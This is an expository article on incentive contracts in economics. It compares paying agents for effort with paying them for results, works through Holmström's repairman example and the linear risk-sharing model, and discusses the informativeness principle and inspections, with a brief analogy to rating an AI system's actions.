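# Paying for effort or paying for results: input-based and output-based incentive contracts

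## What it means to pay for effort or for results

An incentive contract makes a worker's pay depend on something the employer can measure. Input-based pay, most commonly an hourly wage, depends on the work itself, such as hours on site, steps followed or decisions taken. Pay is output-based when it depends on what the work produces, for example units sold or profit earned, as with a piece rate or a sales commission. The two can encourage workers to do different things. How to choose between them and how to combine them are central questions in contract theory, a branch of economics that took its modern form in the 1970s.

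Contract theorists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives as examples of agents an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. The examples in Harris and Raviv's *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (1979) include insurance policyholders and tenant farmers.

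*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) illustrates most of the problem with the example of a machine repairman. The more effort he puts in, the longer the machine runs on average before it breaks down, and the owner earns money in proportion to the running time. His effort is the input, and the money is the output. The output also depends on luck, because a well-kept machine can fail on its first morning and a neglected one can run for years. The owner can see the output in her accounts, but she did not watch the repairman work.

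The same choice arises when a person trains an AI system by rating its actions. She can rate an action before seeing its results, based on what she can foresee, or wait and rate it based on what happened.

### Where the difficulty comes from

If the owner pays the repairman a flat sum whatever happens, the repairman puts in all the effort of working hard and gets none of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when the principal can't see the agent's action and the agent bears its burden. The term is familiar from insurance, where a driver whose policy covers every loss has less reason to drive carefully.

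The Nobel Prize's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), a plain-language account of the theory, traces the difficulty to a combination of conflicting interests and the principal's inability to observe everything the agent does. If either condition were absent, the difficulty would disappear. A repairman who cared about the machine in exactly the same way as its owner would need no incentive, and the sensible contract would be a fixed salary, since an employer can usually bear a bad month more easily than an employee can. An owner who could see every skipped inspection could also pay a fixed salary, withholding it for negligence but not for bad luck.

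### The two constraints on every contract

*Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) describes the standard model as a fixed sequence of events. The principal offers a contract that states what she will pay for each possible output. The agent either accepts it or takes his next-best option. If he accepts, he chooses how much effort to make. His effort and luck then determine the output, and the principal pays him the amount the contract states for that output.

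Because the agent makes two decisions, a contract has to pass two tests. He must prefer signing to walking away, which economists call the participation constraint. And once he has signed, the action the principal wants must be the one he finds most worth taking, which they call the incentive constraint. Write *e* for effort, *x* for output, *s(x)* for the pay the contract attaches to that output, *u* for the agent's satisfaction from money and *C(e)* for what the effort costs him. The principal, if she cares only about average profit, then looks for the contract and the effort level that maximise

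E[*x* − *s(x)*], given effort *e*,

subject to

participation: E[*u(s(x))*] − *C(e)* ≥ what the agent could get elsewhere;

incentive: E[*u(s(x))*] − *C(e)* ≥ the same expression for any other effort he might choose.

E stands for the average over luck. Holmström stresses in his lecture that, because of the participation constraint, the principal ends up paying for any burden of work or risk the contract puts on the agent, who would not sign otherwise. In the model, the principal and the agent therefore share an interest in finding the best contract, though Holmström adds that this need not be so in practice.

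The first-best is the best arrangement the principal could reach if she had to satisfy only the participation constraint, as she would if she could observe the agent's action. The second-best is the best she can do when she must satisfy both constraints. Holmstrom's repairman example illustrates the difference with numbers.

The repairman gets satisfaction of 2√*w* from pay *w*, and effort *e* reduces his satisfaction by *e*². The square root makes him risk-averse. A certain payment of 1/4 is worth 1 to him, while an even chance of 1/2 or nothing, which pays the same on average, is worth only about 0.71. The machine's expected return equals his effort. In the first-best, he makes effort 1 and receives 1/4, however long the machine runs. His satisfaction from the pay exactly offsets the effort, so his net satisfaction is zero.

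If the owner cannot see the agent's effort but still pays him the flat 1/4, the agent will make no effort, keep the money and end up with a payoff of 1 instead of zero. The first-best contract therefore satisfies the participation constraint but not the incentive constraint.

The owner has to tie the repairman's pay to the machine's return to get any work out of him. In the second-best contract that Holmstrom derives, the pay is (1/4 + *x*/2)², where *x* is the return. The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and 9/16 if it brings in 1. Under this contract he makes effort 1/2, half the first-best amount. Holmstrom compares the contracts by adding the owner's expected profit to half of the repairman's expected satisfaction net of effort. This total is 3/4 in the first-best contract and 9/16 in the second-best.

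That total combines the owner's and the repairman's gains, and in this example the repairman is better off under the second-best contract. It leaves him with 3/4 and the owner with a profit of 3/16, or about 0.19. By the same formulas, if she could watch the work, she could leave him just as well off and keep about 0.32. The difference is what she loses by not seeing his effort.

### When the principal can see the action and knows it is the right one

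Two situations take the difficulty away, and they lead to opposite contracts.

In one case, the principal observes the action and knows which action she wants. She can then write what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which pays the agent a fixed sum for taking the agreed action and penalizes anything else. The repairman gets 1/4 for effort 1 and nothing otherwise, so he has nothing to gain by idling. His pay does not depend on output, so if he does the work and the machine breaks on the first day, the owner still pays him in full and bears the loss.

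When both sides can observe effort and the principal does not mind risk, she does best to pay the agent a fixed amount, with no share of the takings. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) derives this from a rule about insurance. Under that rule, the best contract keeps the ratio between what an extra dollar is worth to the principal and what it is worth to the agent the same in every outcome. An extra dollar is always worth the same to a principal who does not mind risk, so it must always be worth the same to the agent too, and that happens only if his pay never varies. The threat of the penalty already gets him to do the work, so making his pay uncertain would not increase his effort, and she would have to compensate him for the uncertainty.

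The forcing contract can also work when no one observes effort, provided output can reveal shirking. If luck plays no part, each output corresponds to one level of effort, so measuring output is as good as measuring effort. Holmström gives a less obvious case in his lecture, in which output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent who makes the agreed effort never produces less than the agreed level, so any lower output proves that he shirked. The principal can therefore pay a fixed wage for output at or above that level and punish heavily below it, with no risk of punishing an agent who made the agreed effort. In both cases pay depends on output, but only because output is evidence of effort.

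Supervision in real workplaces is rarely that good. Harris and Raviv found that the best contract keeps much the same form when the principal observes the agent's action only imperfectly. If the observation is acceptable, the principal pays the agent on a schedule agreed in advance; if not, the agent gets a worse fixed payment, which they interpret as dismissal. They thought this explained why such arrangements are so common. Commenting on their 1976 paper, Holmstrom objected that they had assumed monitors able to catch any amount of shirking with some probability, and that such a monitor is nearly as good as seeing the action itself. Most supervisors can't monitor that well, and his objection seems right for any job where a slightly lazy worker looks just like a diligent one.

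### When the agent can buy the result

The other easy situation is one where the agent does not mind risk and can pay in advance. The principal sells him the whole output for a fixed price, and the agent keeps whatever the work brings in, so the principal does not need to observe his effort. Stole writes that the principal can "sell the enterprise to the agent", and Holmström describes it as renting him the technology.

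Suppose a repairman cares only about his average income. Each unit of effort adds 100 dollars on average to what a machine earns, and effort *e* costs him the equivalent of 50*e*² dollars. The best amount of effort is one unit, because any more would cost him more than it adds to the earnings. With one unit, the machine earns 100 dollars on average and the effort costs 50, which leaves 50. If the owner sells him the machine's earnings for 50 dollars, he chooses one unit, because he pays the same price however hard he works and keeps every extra dollar. If she instead let him keep half the earnings, he would choose half a unit, and only 37.50 dollars would be left over between them.

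Harris and Raviv proved a general version for a risk-neutral agent. Any contract, including one that uses full knowledge of what the agent did, gives the principal some average income. She can replace it with a contract under which the agent pays her exactly that sum and keeps the output. She is then as well off as before if she does not mind risk, and better off if she does, because her income is now certain. The agent is no worse off, because he could act as he did under the old contract and have the same average income. The principal therefore has no use for information about his effort.

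Farm tenancy shows how the sale works in practice and where it goes wrong. A lecture on land contracts published by MIT OpenCourseWare uses as its benchmark a tenant who rents a field for a fixed fee. Because the fee is the same however much he grows, he works the land as its owner would. But harvests are uncertain, and the tenant bears all of that risk. He is typically poor, and may want protection from a bad year more than the landlord does. He may also not have the money to pay the rent before the harvest. An employee asked to buy a share of a factory's profit would be in the same position.

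### Four complications

Of the two easy contracts, the forcing contract makes the principal bear all the risk, and the sale makes the agent bear it. Most jobs don't meet the conditions for either. *Incentives in Principal-Agent Relationships* (Sappington 1991) begins its survey with the frictions central to incentive problems. Four of them account for most of the difficulty in choosing whether to pay for effort or for results. A surgeon's job, the example in *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* (Bryan 2016), involves all four.

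Surgeons, like most people who live on their earnings, are risk-averse. Some patients do badly through bad luck, so a hospital that pays by outcome has to offer high bonuses to compensate surgeons for the risk (economists call the extra a risk premium). In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom explained more generally that pay both allocates risk and rewards productive work, and that these two functions conflict when the worker is risk-averse.

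Noisy measures of an agent's work do harm when the agent is risk-averse. A patient's recovery depends on everyone in the operating room as well as the surgeon, and the number of mistakes to expect from a competent surgeon changes with training and technology in ways that are hard to know. An agent who did not mind risk would accept a noisy measure of his work as readily as an exact one, as long as it was right on average, but a risk-averse agent dislikes the variation in pay that noise causes. A hospital can reduce the noise by looking at further evidence, such as how surgeons elsewhere are doing. Holmstrom's 1979 article contains a rule, the informativeness principle, for deciding which further evidence is worth using.

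A surgeon can also divide her effort between cutting the hospital's costs, keeping patients comfortable, getting a good medical result and teaching younger colleagues. If the hospital pays for only one or two of these, the others may suffer. This is the multitask problem, and it can occur even when nobody minds risk and every measurement is exact. In one of the models in Holmström's lecture, the agent can raise a perfectly accurate performance measure either by useful work or by manipulation, and any pay attached to the measure rewards both. Input measures have the same weakness, since paying for hours in the operating room would reward the surgeon for spending more time there, whether or not it was useful. Selling the agent the entire result would avoid the problem because everything of value would be rewarded, but a surgeon cannot buy her patients' health.

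The last complication is that agents often know more than their principals about which action is best. This is a problem for the forcing contract, which requires the principal to name the right action beforehand. A hospital administrator can check that the surgeon was present and followed the checklist. He probably cannot tell whether this patient needed this operation, and if he pays for operations he may get some that nobody needed. Selling the output to the agent is less affected by this problem. In a second version of their model, Harris and Raviv let the agent see how luck has turned out before choosing his effort, while the principal sees only the output. If the agent does not mind risk and his dislike of effort does not depend on his income, selling him the output is still the best contract, because he keeps the gains from using what he knows. The proof assumes that the two parties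 sign before the agent learns anything the principal does not know.

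## Theory: what it costs to make pay depend on results

Contracts that pay the agent a fixed sum plus a share of the result, such as a salary with a commission, fall between a flat wage and an outright sale. A bigger share makes the agent work harder but raises the risk premium the principal must pay. Economists usually study this tradeoff with a linear model, in which every extra dollar of output adds the same amount to the agent's pay.

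### The linear model

A salesman makes effort *e*, and his output is

*x* = *e* + noise.

The noise stands for everything he does not control, such as the weather or a rival's discount. It is zero on average and follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ², so a larger σ² means that output strays further from effort. His employer sees only *x* and pays him

*f* + β*x*,

where *f* is a fixed sum and β is his share of the output. Effort costs him the equivalent of *ce*²/2 in money, so each extra unit is harder than the last.

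The model also assumes that his dislike of risk is constant, which means that he would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether he was rich or poor. The number *r* measures how strong the dislike is. Together with the bell curve, this assumption gives a simple rule: an uncertain income is worth its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. The salesman's pay varies only because he receives β times the noise, and the variance of that is β²σ². The contract is therefore worth this much to him:

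*f* + β*e* − *ce*²/2 − *r*β²σ²/2.

The last term is the risk premium. Because it contains β², doubling his share makes it four times as large.

He now chooses his effort. A little more effort brings him β per unit and costs him *ce* per unit, so he stops where the two are equal, at

*e* = β/*c*.

Neither the fixed sum nor the noise appears in this expression, so under a given contract he works just as hard in an unpredictable market as in a steady one. The fixed sum affects only whether he signs.

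The employer sets the fixed sum just high enough for him to sign. If his next-best option is worth nothing, his average pay has to cover his effort and his risk, which leaves her an average profit of

*e* − *ce*²/2 − *r*β²σ²/2.

Putting β/*c* in place of *e* turns this into β/*c* − β²/(2*c*) − *r*β²σ²/2. A small rise in β then adds to her profit at the rate 1/*c* − β/*c* − *r*βσ². She should raise the share until this rate reaches zero, which happens at

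β = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

At that share her profit is β/(2*c*). If she could see his effort, she would ask for *e* = 1/*c*, pay a flat wage that covers its cost and keep 1/(2*c*). So β is also the fraction of this first-best profit that she gets. Stole derives this relation in his notes.

### The model in numbers

Let *c* = 1, *r* = 2 and σ² = 1. The best share is then 1/3, and the fixed sum is 1/18. The salesman makes effort 1/3 and produces 1/3 on average. His effort costs 1/18 and the risk premium is 1/9, so the employer keeps the remaining surplus of 1/6. If she could observe his effort, he would make effort 1 and the surplus would be 1/2.

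Hidden effort thus costs her 1/3. Two-thirds of that loss arises because he works less than he would if she could observe his effort, and the rest is the risk premium. A larger share would make him work harder, but the premium would rise by more than the gain in output net of his effort cost. If she sold him the whole output, he would make the first-best effort, which is worth 1/2 after its cost, but she would have to pay him 1 for bearing the risk. The pair would be 1/2 worse off than with no contract. With these numbers, any share above 2/3 loses money.

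In the next table, *c* stays at 1 and *r* at 2, and only the variance of the noise changes. Because *c* = 1, effort equals the share.

| Variance σ² | Best share β | Risk premium | Surplus | Surplus if effort is observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

When luck does not affect output, the salesman keeps everything he produces and the first-best is achievable. As the noise grows, the employer pays a larger share of his income as a fixed sum, until he has little reason to work. The risk premium is no larger at a variance of 1 than at 0.25, and it is smaller at 4, because by then the employer has removed most of the incentive. In a very uncertain job, the main loss from noise is the work that nobody does, which a firm's accounts would not record.

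The gap between the last two columns is the most the employer would pay for a supervisor who could observe effort exactly. It is 0.17 at a variance of 0.25 and 0.44 at a variance of 4. The linear model's main lesson for choosing between inputs and outputs is that observing the work is worth more when luck affects the result more. A second measurement that removes some of the noise has the same effect on the share as a smaller σ².

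The share also falls when *c* rises. Holmström explains that when effort cost is steep, a larger share gets little extra work out of the agent, but the risk premium on that share is the same.

### Why the pay is a straight line

So far the employer has chosen only the size of the share, without considering a bonus for reaching a target or a fine for falling short. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that in this same setting she could do much better by paying a flat wage and imposing a ruinous fine if output falls below some extremely low level. By lowering that level and raising the fine, she can get as close as she likes to the first-best profit.

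The trick works because the bell curve has thin tails. With σ² = 1, an output of −4 (a heavy loss) is about 90 times as likely from a salesman who makes no effort as from one who makes effort 1, and an output of −9 is more than 13,000 times as likely. A fine charged only for outputs that low almost never falls on a salesman who makes the effort, so he needs almost no extra pay to accept the risk, yet the fine is large enough to stop him idling. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and it also requires fines with no upper limit. But the linear formula comes from the same assumptions, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to rule out the fine.

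Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave a reason for paying a constant commission by modelling an agent who acts more than once. In Mirrlees's example the salesman chooses his effort only once. If he can watch his results and adjust, he can idle while things go well and work only when output falls towards the level that triggers the fine. Targets have a similar weakness, because a salesman who has already reached his monthly target, or has no hope of reaching it, does best to save his next sale for the following month. With a constant commission, the next sale is worth the same to him whatever has happened so far.

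In the simplest version of their model, the agent sells one unit or none in each of many periods, and he sees his past sales before he chooses his effort. The employer pays him at the end and can base the pay on his full sales history. Because the agent's dislike of risk does not depend on how much he has earned, each period poses the same problem, and the best contract pays a base sum plus the same commission for every sale. When the periods become very short, total sales behave like effort plus bell-curve noise, and the employer's problem becomes the one-shot model above with linear pay.

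The result is narrower than many of its users assume. Stole points out that pay is linear in the number of times each kind of outcome occurs, not necessarily in money. An agent can be paid a different amount for three sales of 50 than for one sale of 150 and two failures. In the continuous-time version, pay is linear in total profit if the employer sees only total profit. Hellwig and Schmidt showed in *Discrete–Time Approximations of the Holmström–Milgrom Brownian–Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (2002) that this is also nearly true with short periods, if the employer sees only the final total and the agent can destroy profits unnoticed.

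Researchers also disagree about what drives the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed it partly to the many ways an agent can exploit a complicated contract. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, replied that linearity comes from the repetition, because the agent's attitude to risk makes each moment look like the one before. Stole's notes support Carroll on this. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, obtained simple contracts without this attitude to risk. They assumed that the agent sees each period's luck before he acts, so the contract has to motivate him in every situation, not just on average.

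### Linear pay when the principal does not know the agent's options

Carroll's own defence of linear pay assumes a principal who knows some of the actions open to the agent. There may be others, and she has no idea how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the worst that could happen to her under it. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero.

Suppose the principal knows of one action, which costs the agent 100 and always produces 900. She offers him a third of the output. He can earn 300 from this action, or 200 after his costs, so he will switch to an unknown action only if it leaves him at least 200 after costs. His pay would then be at least 200, since no action has a negative cost. She receives two dollars for every dollar he gets, so she is sure of at least 400 on average, whichever action he takes.

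A contract could instead pay him 300 whenever output reaches 450. If he takes the known action, both of them earn the same as under the one-third share. But if he could also produce 450 at no cost, he would do that under the target contract, collecting 300 and leaving her 150. Under the share, he would earn only 150 that way, so he would stay with the known action.

Carroll proved that no fixed contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. She knows only a minimum for the agent's income, and she can turn it into a minimum for her own only by tying the two incomes together in a constant ratio. The best share to give the agent is the square root of the known action's cost divided by its average output, which here is √(100/900), or 1/3. That share guarantees her 400, compared with 375 for a quarter and 350 for a half.

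Carroll's theorem gives a reason why real employers, who rarely know everything their staff could do, might prefer a plain commission to a more complicated scheme. It does not justify the formula β = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²), because Carroll's agent does not mind risk and his share does not depend on the variance of output. If the principal did know every action the agent could take, her best contract would generally not be linear, and Carroll warned other economists against citing his theorem to justify linear pay in models where she does.

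Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that the principal can guarantee herself more by drawing the agent's share at random before she offers it, since no single unknown action is the worst one for every share. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, showed that whatever contracts she draws from, she does at least as well by making each of them linear. By the formula in that paper, her guarantee in the example above rises from 400 to about 511 if she draws a share between zero and roughly 0.43. The gain depends on the agent's options not being chosen in response to the draw.

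*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) includes a theorem that supports linear contracts on different grounds. If the principal knows what each action costs and what it yields on average, but not how the results vary around that average, linear pay again gives her the best guarantee. If she does know how the results vary, a linear contract can fall short of the best possible contract. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the number of actions.

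### An agent with no money to lose

Carroll's theorem assumes a floor under the agent's pay, which economists call limited liability. Without the floor, a principal would sell the output for a fixed price to an agent who does not mind risk, as in the repairman's case. The floor makes paying for results expensive even when the risk premium is zero.

In a simple example, a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if he does not. The effort costs him 10. He cares only about his average income, his next-best option is worth nothing, and the principal cannot fine him. If she could see the effort, she would pay him 10 for it.

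If she sees only whether the project succeeds, she pays a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. He makes the effort if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

so the bonus must be at least 25. His expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, twice what the effort costs him, and he keeps 10 as a rent. She cannot avoid paying it. An idle agent would still collect the bonus four times in ten, which is worth 10 to him for no work, so working has to leave him at least as well off.

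She could remove the rent with fines. If she paid him 15 for success and charged him 10 for failure, the gap would still be 25, but his average pay would fall to 10. The linear model implicitly allows such contracts. At a variance of 0.25 in the table above, the fixed sum is −1/9, so the salesman has to pay his employer before he earns anything.

The rent transfers money from the principal to the agent, but it also affects whether she asks him to make an effort. Suppose success is worth 40 to her. Effort raises the expected value of the project by 16 and costs 10, so it is worth making. With the bonus, however, she earns 32 − 20 = 12, while she earns 16 if she pays nothing and lets him idle, so she lets him idle. If she can see his effort, she wants it whenever success is worth more than 25, but if she has to pay for results, she wants it only when success is worth more than 50.

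Luck makes this worse. If a coin toss decided the outcome half the time, the chance of success would be 0.65 with effort and 0.45 without, so the bonus would have to rise to 50, and the rent would rise to 22.50.

### The predicted trade-off between risk and incentives

Under the linear model, if two jobs differ only in how much luck affects the results, the riskier job should have weaker result pay. In the table, raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the share from a third to a ninth. Economists can check this prediction against the pay of real workers.

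The jobs do have to be alike in other respects, which is hard to ensure because people who mind risk less may choose the riskier jobs. If the salesmen in the market with variance 4 have a risk aversion of 0.5 instead of 2, their best share is 1/3, the same as in the calmer market. A researcher comparing the two markets would then find no trade-off, even though the model holds in both.

The prediction also applies only to agents who dislike risk, and it need not hold for agents whose pay cannot fall below a floor. In the project example, adding the coin toss doubled the bonus the principal must offer to get the effort. If success is valuable enough that she still wants the effort, pay depends more strongly on results in the job where luck plays a larger part.

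## Theory: which measurements belong in the contract

The contracts discussed so far pay only for the final result, but the employer usually knows more than that. A sales manager reads call records, hears from customers and can find out what rival firms sold that month. Under Holmstrom's (1979) informativeness principle, basing pay on a further measurement improves the contract if and only if the measurement adds information about the agent's action to what the contract already uses. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, independently proved part of this result, that any such information is worth having.

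### Results as evidence of effort

The principle comes from a formula for the best contract when the principal sees only the result. Suppose the agent can either work hard or idle, and a principal who does not mind risk wants him to work hard. Write *H(x)* for the probability of result *x* if he works hard and *L(x)* for its probability if he idles. Holmström shows in his lecture that the best pay *s(x)* satisfies

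1/*u*′(*s(x)*) = λ + μ[1 − *L(x)*/*H(x)*] for every result *x*.

Here *u*′ is the satisfaction the agent gets from one more dollar. An extra dollar is worth less to him the more he is paid, so the left side rises with his pay. The constant λ comes from the participation constraint and μ from the incentive constraint, and both are positive.

If μ were zero, the agent would get the same pay whatever the result, as in the first-best. The result affects his pay only through the ratio *L(x)*/*H(x)*, which measures how much more likely that result is from an idle agent than from a hard-working one. He gets more than the flat wage when the ratio is below 1, which is evidence of hard work, and less when it is above 1. The difference grows as the ratio moves further from 1.

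Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if he idles. For success, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, so the bracket equals 1/2. Failure has probability 0.2 if he works and 0.6 if he idles, so the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the bracket equals −2. Failure is stronger evidence of idling than success is of work, so the contract should respond more sharply to failure.

Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks like a statistical judgment about the agent's effort, because the principal designed the contract to make him work hard and knows that he did. Pay must still depend on the evidence because the agent looks ahead, and only the greater chance of a badly paid result keeps him from idling.

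One consequence is that the best contract sometimes pays less for a better result. Suppose hard work adds 1 to output and a coin toss adds either 0 or 10. An agent who works produces 1 or 11, and an idle one produces 0 or 10, so an output of 1 is evidence of work and an output of 10 is evidence of idling. Even with a little extra noise, the best contract pays more for 1 than for 10. Few employers would offer such a contract, and it would fail if the agent could destroy output, because an idle agent who produced 10 could destroy 9 and collect the higher pay.

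When the agent can choose any level of effort, the bracket becomes the proportional change in the probability of *x* as effort rises slightly. For Holmstrom's repairman, whose effort *e* is the machine's average running time, this is (*x* − *e*)/*e*². It is positive when the machine outlasts its average and negative when it breaks down sooner. Since he gets satisfaction 2√*w* from pay *w*, the left side of the formula is the square root of his pay, and the contract is

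√*s(x)* = λ + μ(*x* − *e*)/*e*².

In the numerical version, Holmstrom adds the repairman's satisfaction to the owner's profit with a weight λ of 1/2. The best effort is then 1/2 and μ is 1/8, so √*s(x)* = 1/4 + *x*/2, which gives the contract (1/4 + *x*/2)². When the machine runs for its average time, the repairman gets 1/4, the same as his first-best wage. The total of 9/16 is 3/16 below the first-best 3/4, and no further measurement could raise it by more than that.

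### When a further measurement helps

Let *y* be something else that both parties can observe, such as a supervisor's rating. It should affect pay if the evidence about effort depends on *y* as well as on *x*. It has no value when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *e*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *e*).

Effort appears only in *h*, and *h* does not contain *y*. So once the principal knows *x*, every value of *y* is as likely after hard work as after idling. Statisticians call *x* a sufficient statistic for effort because it contains all the evidence about effort that *x* and *y* together provide.

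Household insurance shows that even a very costly result can be irrelevant to the contract. A householder who locks his doors makes a burglary less likely, but the locks have no effect on how much a burglar takes once he is inside. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss therefore adds no evidence about whether the doors were locked. A risk-neutral insurer should charge the householder the same deductible after any burglary, however large the loss, and cover the rest. Careful driving is different if it makes accidents milder as well as rarer. The damage is then evidence of how carefully the driver drove, and he should usually pay more when the damage is greater.

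Tying pay to an uninformative measurement does harm because it exposes the agent to risk without giving him a reason to work. Suppose the owner tosses a coin and pays the repairman 1/16 or 9/16. His average satisfaction is 1, the same as from a certain payment of 1/4. The coin toss costs the owner 5/16 on average, and his effort does not affect it, so she can switch to the certain payment and save 1/16 without changing what he does. Holmstrom's proof makes the same replacement at each result *x*, under the assumption that working harder does not change the agent's attitude to risk.

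Holmstrom argues that even a very noisy measurement can improve the contract if it is informative, because the contract can give it a very small weight. The principal raises pay slightly after readings that are more common when the agent works and lowers it slightly after the others. Halving these adjustments halves the incentive they provide but cuts the risk premium to a quarter, so if they are small enough, the incentive is worth more than the added risk.

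In the linear model from the last section, with *c* = 1, *r* = 2 and a noise variance of 1, the salesman gets 1/3 of his output. One more unit of effort would produce 1 and cost him about 1/3, so the pair would gain about 2/3. Suppose his employer also gets a rating equal to his effort plus independent noise with variance 100. If she also pays him 0.01 per point of the rating, she loses, because the extra effort is worth about 0.007 and the extra risk premium is 0.01. If she pays him 0.001 per point, she gains, because the extra effort is worth about 0.0007 and the extra premium is 0.0001.

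Holmstrom shows that the principal can improve the contract without using every detail of a measurement. She can divide the readings into good and bad and pay a different amount for each. He thought this might explain why such two-level schemes, which are easy to administer, are common.

### The repairman's machine with a second component

Holmstrom extends the repairman example by adding a component the repairman does not control. The machine stops as soon as either component fails. On average, his component lasts *e*, as before, and the other lasts *k*. If the owner can find out which one failed, she learns something about his work that she cannot learn from the running time.

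To see what the knowledge is worth, let *e* and *k* both be 1/2, so that each component causes half of all breakdowns and the machine runs for 1/4 on average. Keep λ at 1/2 and hold effort at 1/2 under both contracts. (The owner would really ask for less effort than this, because the machine now earns less.)

Under Holmstrom's formulas, the owner pays the repairman 4*x*² if she can't tell which component failed. If she can, she pays *x*² when his component failed and (*x* + 1/2)² when the other one did. For the same running time, he always gets more if the failure was outside his control.

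Both contracts make him choose effort 1/2 and leave him equally well off. His average pay is 1/2 when the owner doesn't know the cause of the breakdown and 3/8 when she does. A flat wage of 1/4 would be worth as much to him, so the risk in his pay costs her 1/4 in the first case and 1/8 in the second. When she doesn't know the cause, she has to raise his pay steeply with running time to get any effort from him. A machine that runs for a time of 1 then earns him 4, compared with 1 or 2.25, depending on the cause, when she knows it.

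The more reliable the other component is, the less she gains by checking, because she can take it for granted that his component failed.

### Effort and results in one contract

If the owner had a camera that showed exactly how hard the repairman works, the running time would add no evidence of his effort, and the forcing contract would be the best she could offer.

A blurred camera should share the contract with results. In the linear model, let output *x* have noise variance 1, and let a supervisor's rating *y* equal effort plus separate noise with variance 0.25. The agent gets a fixed sum plus β₁*x* + β₂*y*. Another unit of effort raises both measures by one, so he chooses

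*e* = (β₁ + β₂)/*c*,

and his risk premium is *r*(β₁² × 1 + β₂² × 0.25)/2. For any given total share, the premium is smallest when the two shares are in inverse proportion to the variances. The rating is four times as precise as output, so it should get four times the share.

Combined in this way, the two measures work like a single measure with variance 1/(1/1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2. With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, the formula for a single measure gives a total share of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.71, split into about 0.57 on the rating and 0.14 on output. The surplus is about 0.36, compared with 0.17 if she pays only for output and 0.33 if she pays only for the rating.

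The next table keeps the noise in output at 1 and varies the noise in the rating.

| Variance of the rating's noise | Share on output | Share on the rating | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.33 | none | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

As the rating improves, the agent's total share rises and the part of it that depends on output shrinks. An employer whose rating has variance 0.25 gains only 0.02 by paying for output as well. If measuring output costs her more than that, she should pay for the rating alone.

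Employment contracts rarely mention supervision in this way. Holmstrom notes that firms use supervisors' observations anyway, and suggests that concern for their reputation among workers keeps firms from abusing this practice.

Information about luck can be as useful as information about effort. Suppose the state of the market, which the employer can look up, accounts for 0.75 of the variance in the salesman's output. The market alone is no evidence of his effort, but if he sold little in a good market, he probably did not work hard, and if he sold the same amount in a bad one, he may have. Paying him on his sales minus the market's effect cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25, which doubles both his share and the surplus.

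In an extreme case, the result contains no evidence of the agent's effort. Holmström gives the example of a natural disaster that destroys a crop, after which the landowner should not hold the farm workers responsible for the harvest. Comparing an agent with others in the same trade is another way to remove shared luck. Such comparisons seem to break the accountants' rule that pay should depend only on what the agent controls, since he does not control his rivals. Holmström interprets the rule to mean that pay should depend on the most informative measure available, which may include things beyond the agent's control.

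He also warns against removing luck from pay in every case where it is possible. Comparing coworkers can discourage them from helping each other. An oil company that took the oil price out of its executives' pay entirely would distort their investment decisions, which ought to respond to the price.

### Checking only some of the time

Measuring effort costs money, but Holmstrom points out that the principal can limit it to cases where the result is bad. A hospital, for example, could review only the operations that went wrong. The principal can also check at random. Suppose an agent saves 10 in effort by idling, a check always catches him and the fine is 2,000. If she checks one time in a hundred, he pays an average fine of 20 for idling, which is more than he saves. If the information is exact and fines have no limit, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough to deter idling.

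These methods work only if the agent has pay to lose. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, shows that an informative measurement may have no value when pay cannot fall below a minimum. If the agent already gets nothing after a bad result, an unfavourable rating cannot lower his pay further.

For such an agent, it can be better to check after good results. In the project example, the agent's effort costs him 10 and the principal has to promise him a bonus of 25 for success. If she checks a fraction *p* of successful projects and withholds the bonus when she finds that he idled, an idle agent collects the bonus with probability 0.4(1 − *p*), so the bonus needs to be only 25/(1 + *p*). If she checks one success in four, the bonus falls to 20 and the agent's average pay falls from 20 to 16. If the agent works, she checks one project in five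 on average, so the policy is worth having if a check costs less than 20. Checking failed projects would gain her nothing.

*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a general version of this choice between paying more and checking more. The principal can inspect a set of actions, at a cost that depends on the set, and withhold pay if she finds that the agent did not take the agreed action. The paper shows how to find the best scheme without randomization.

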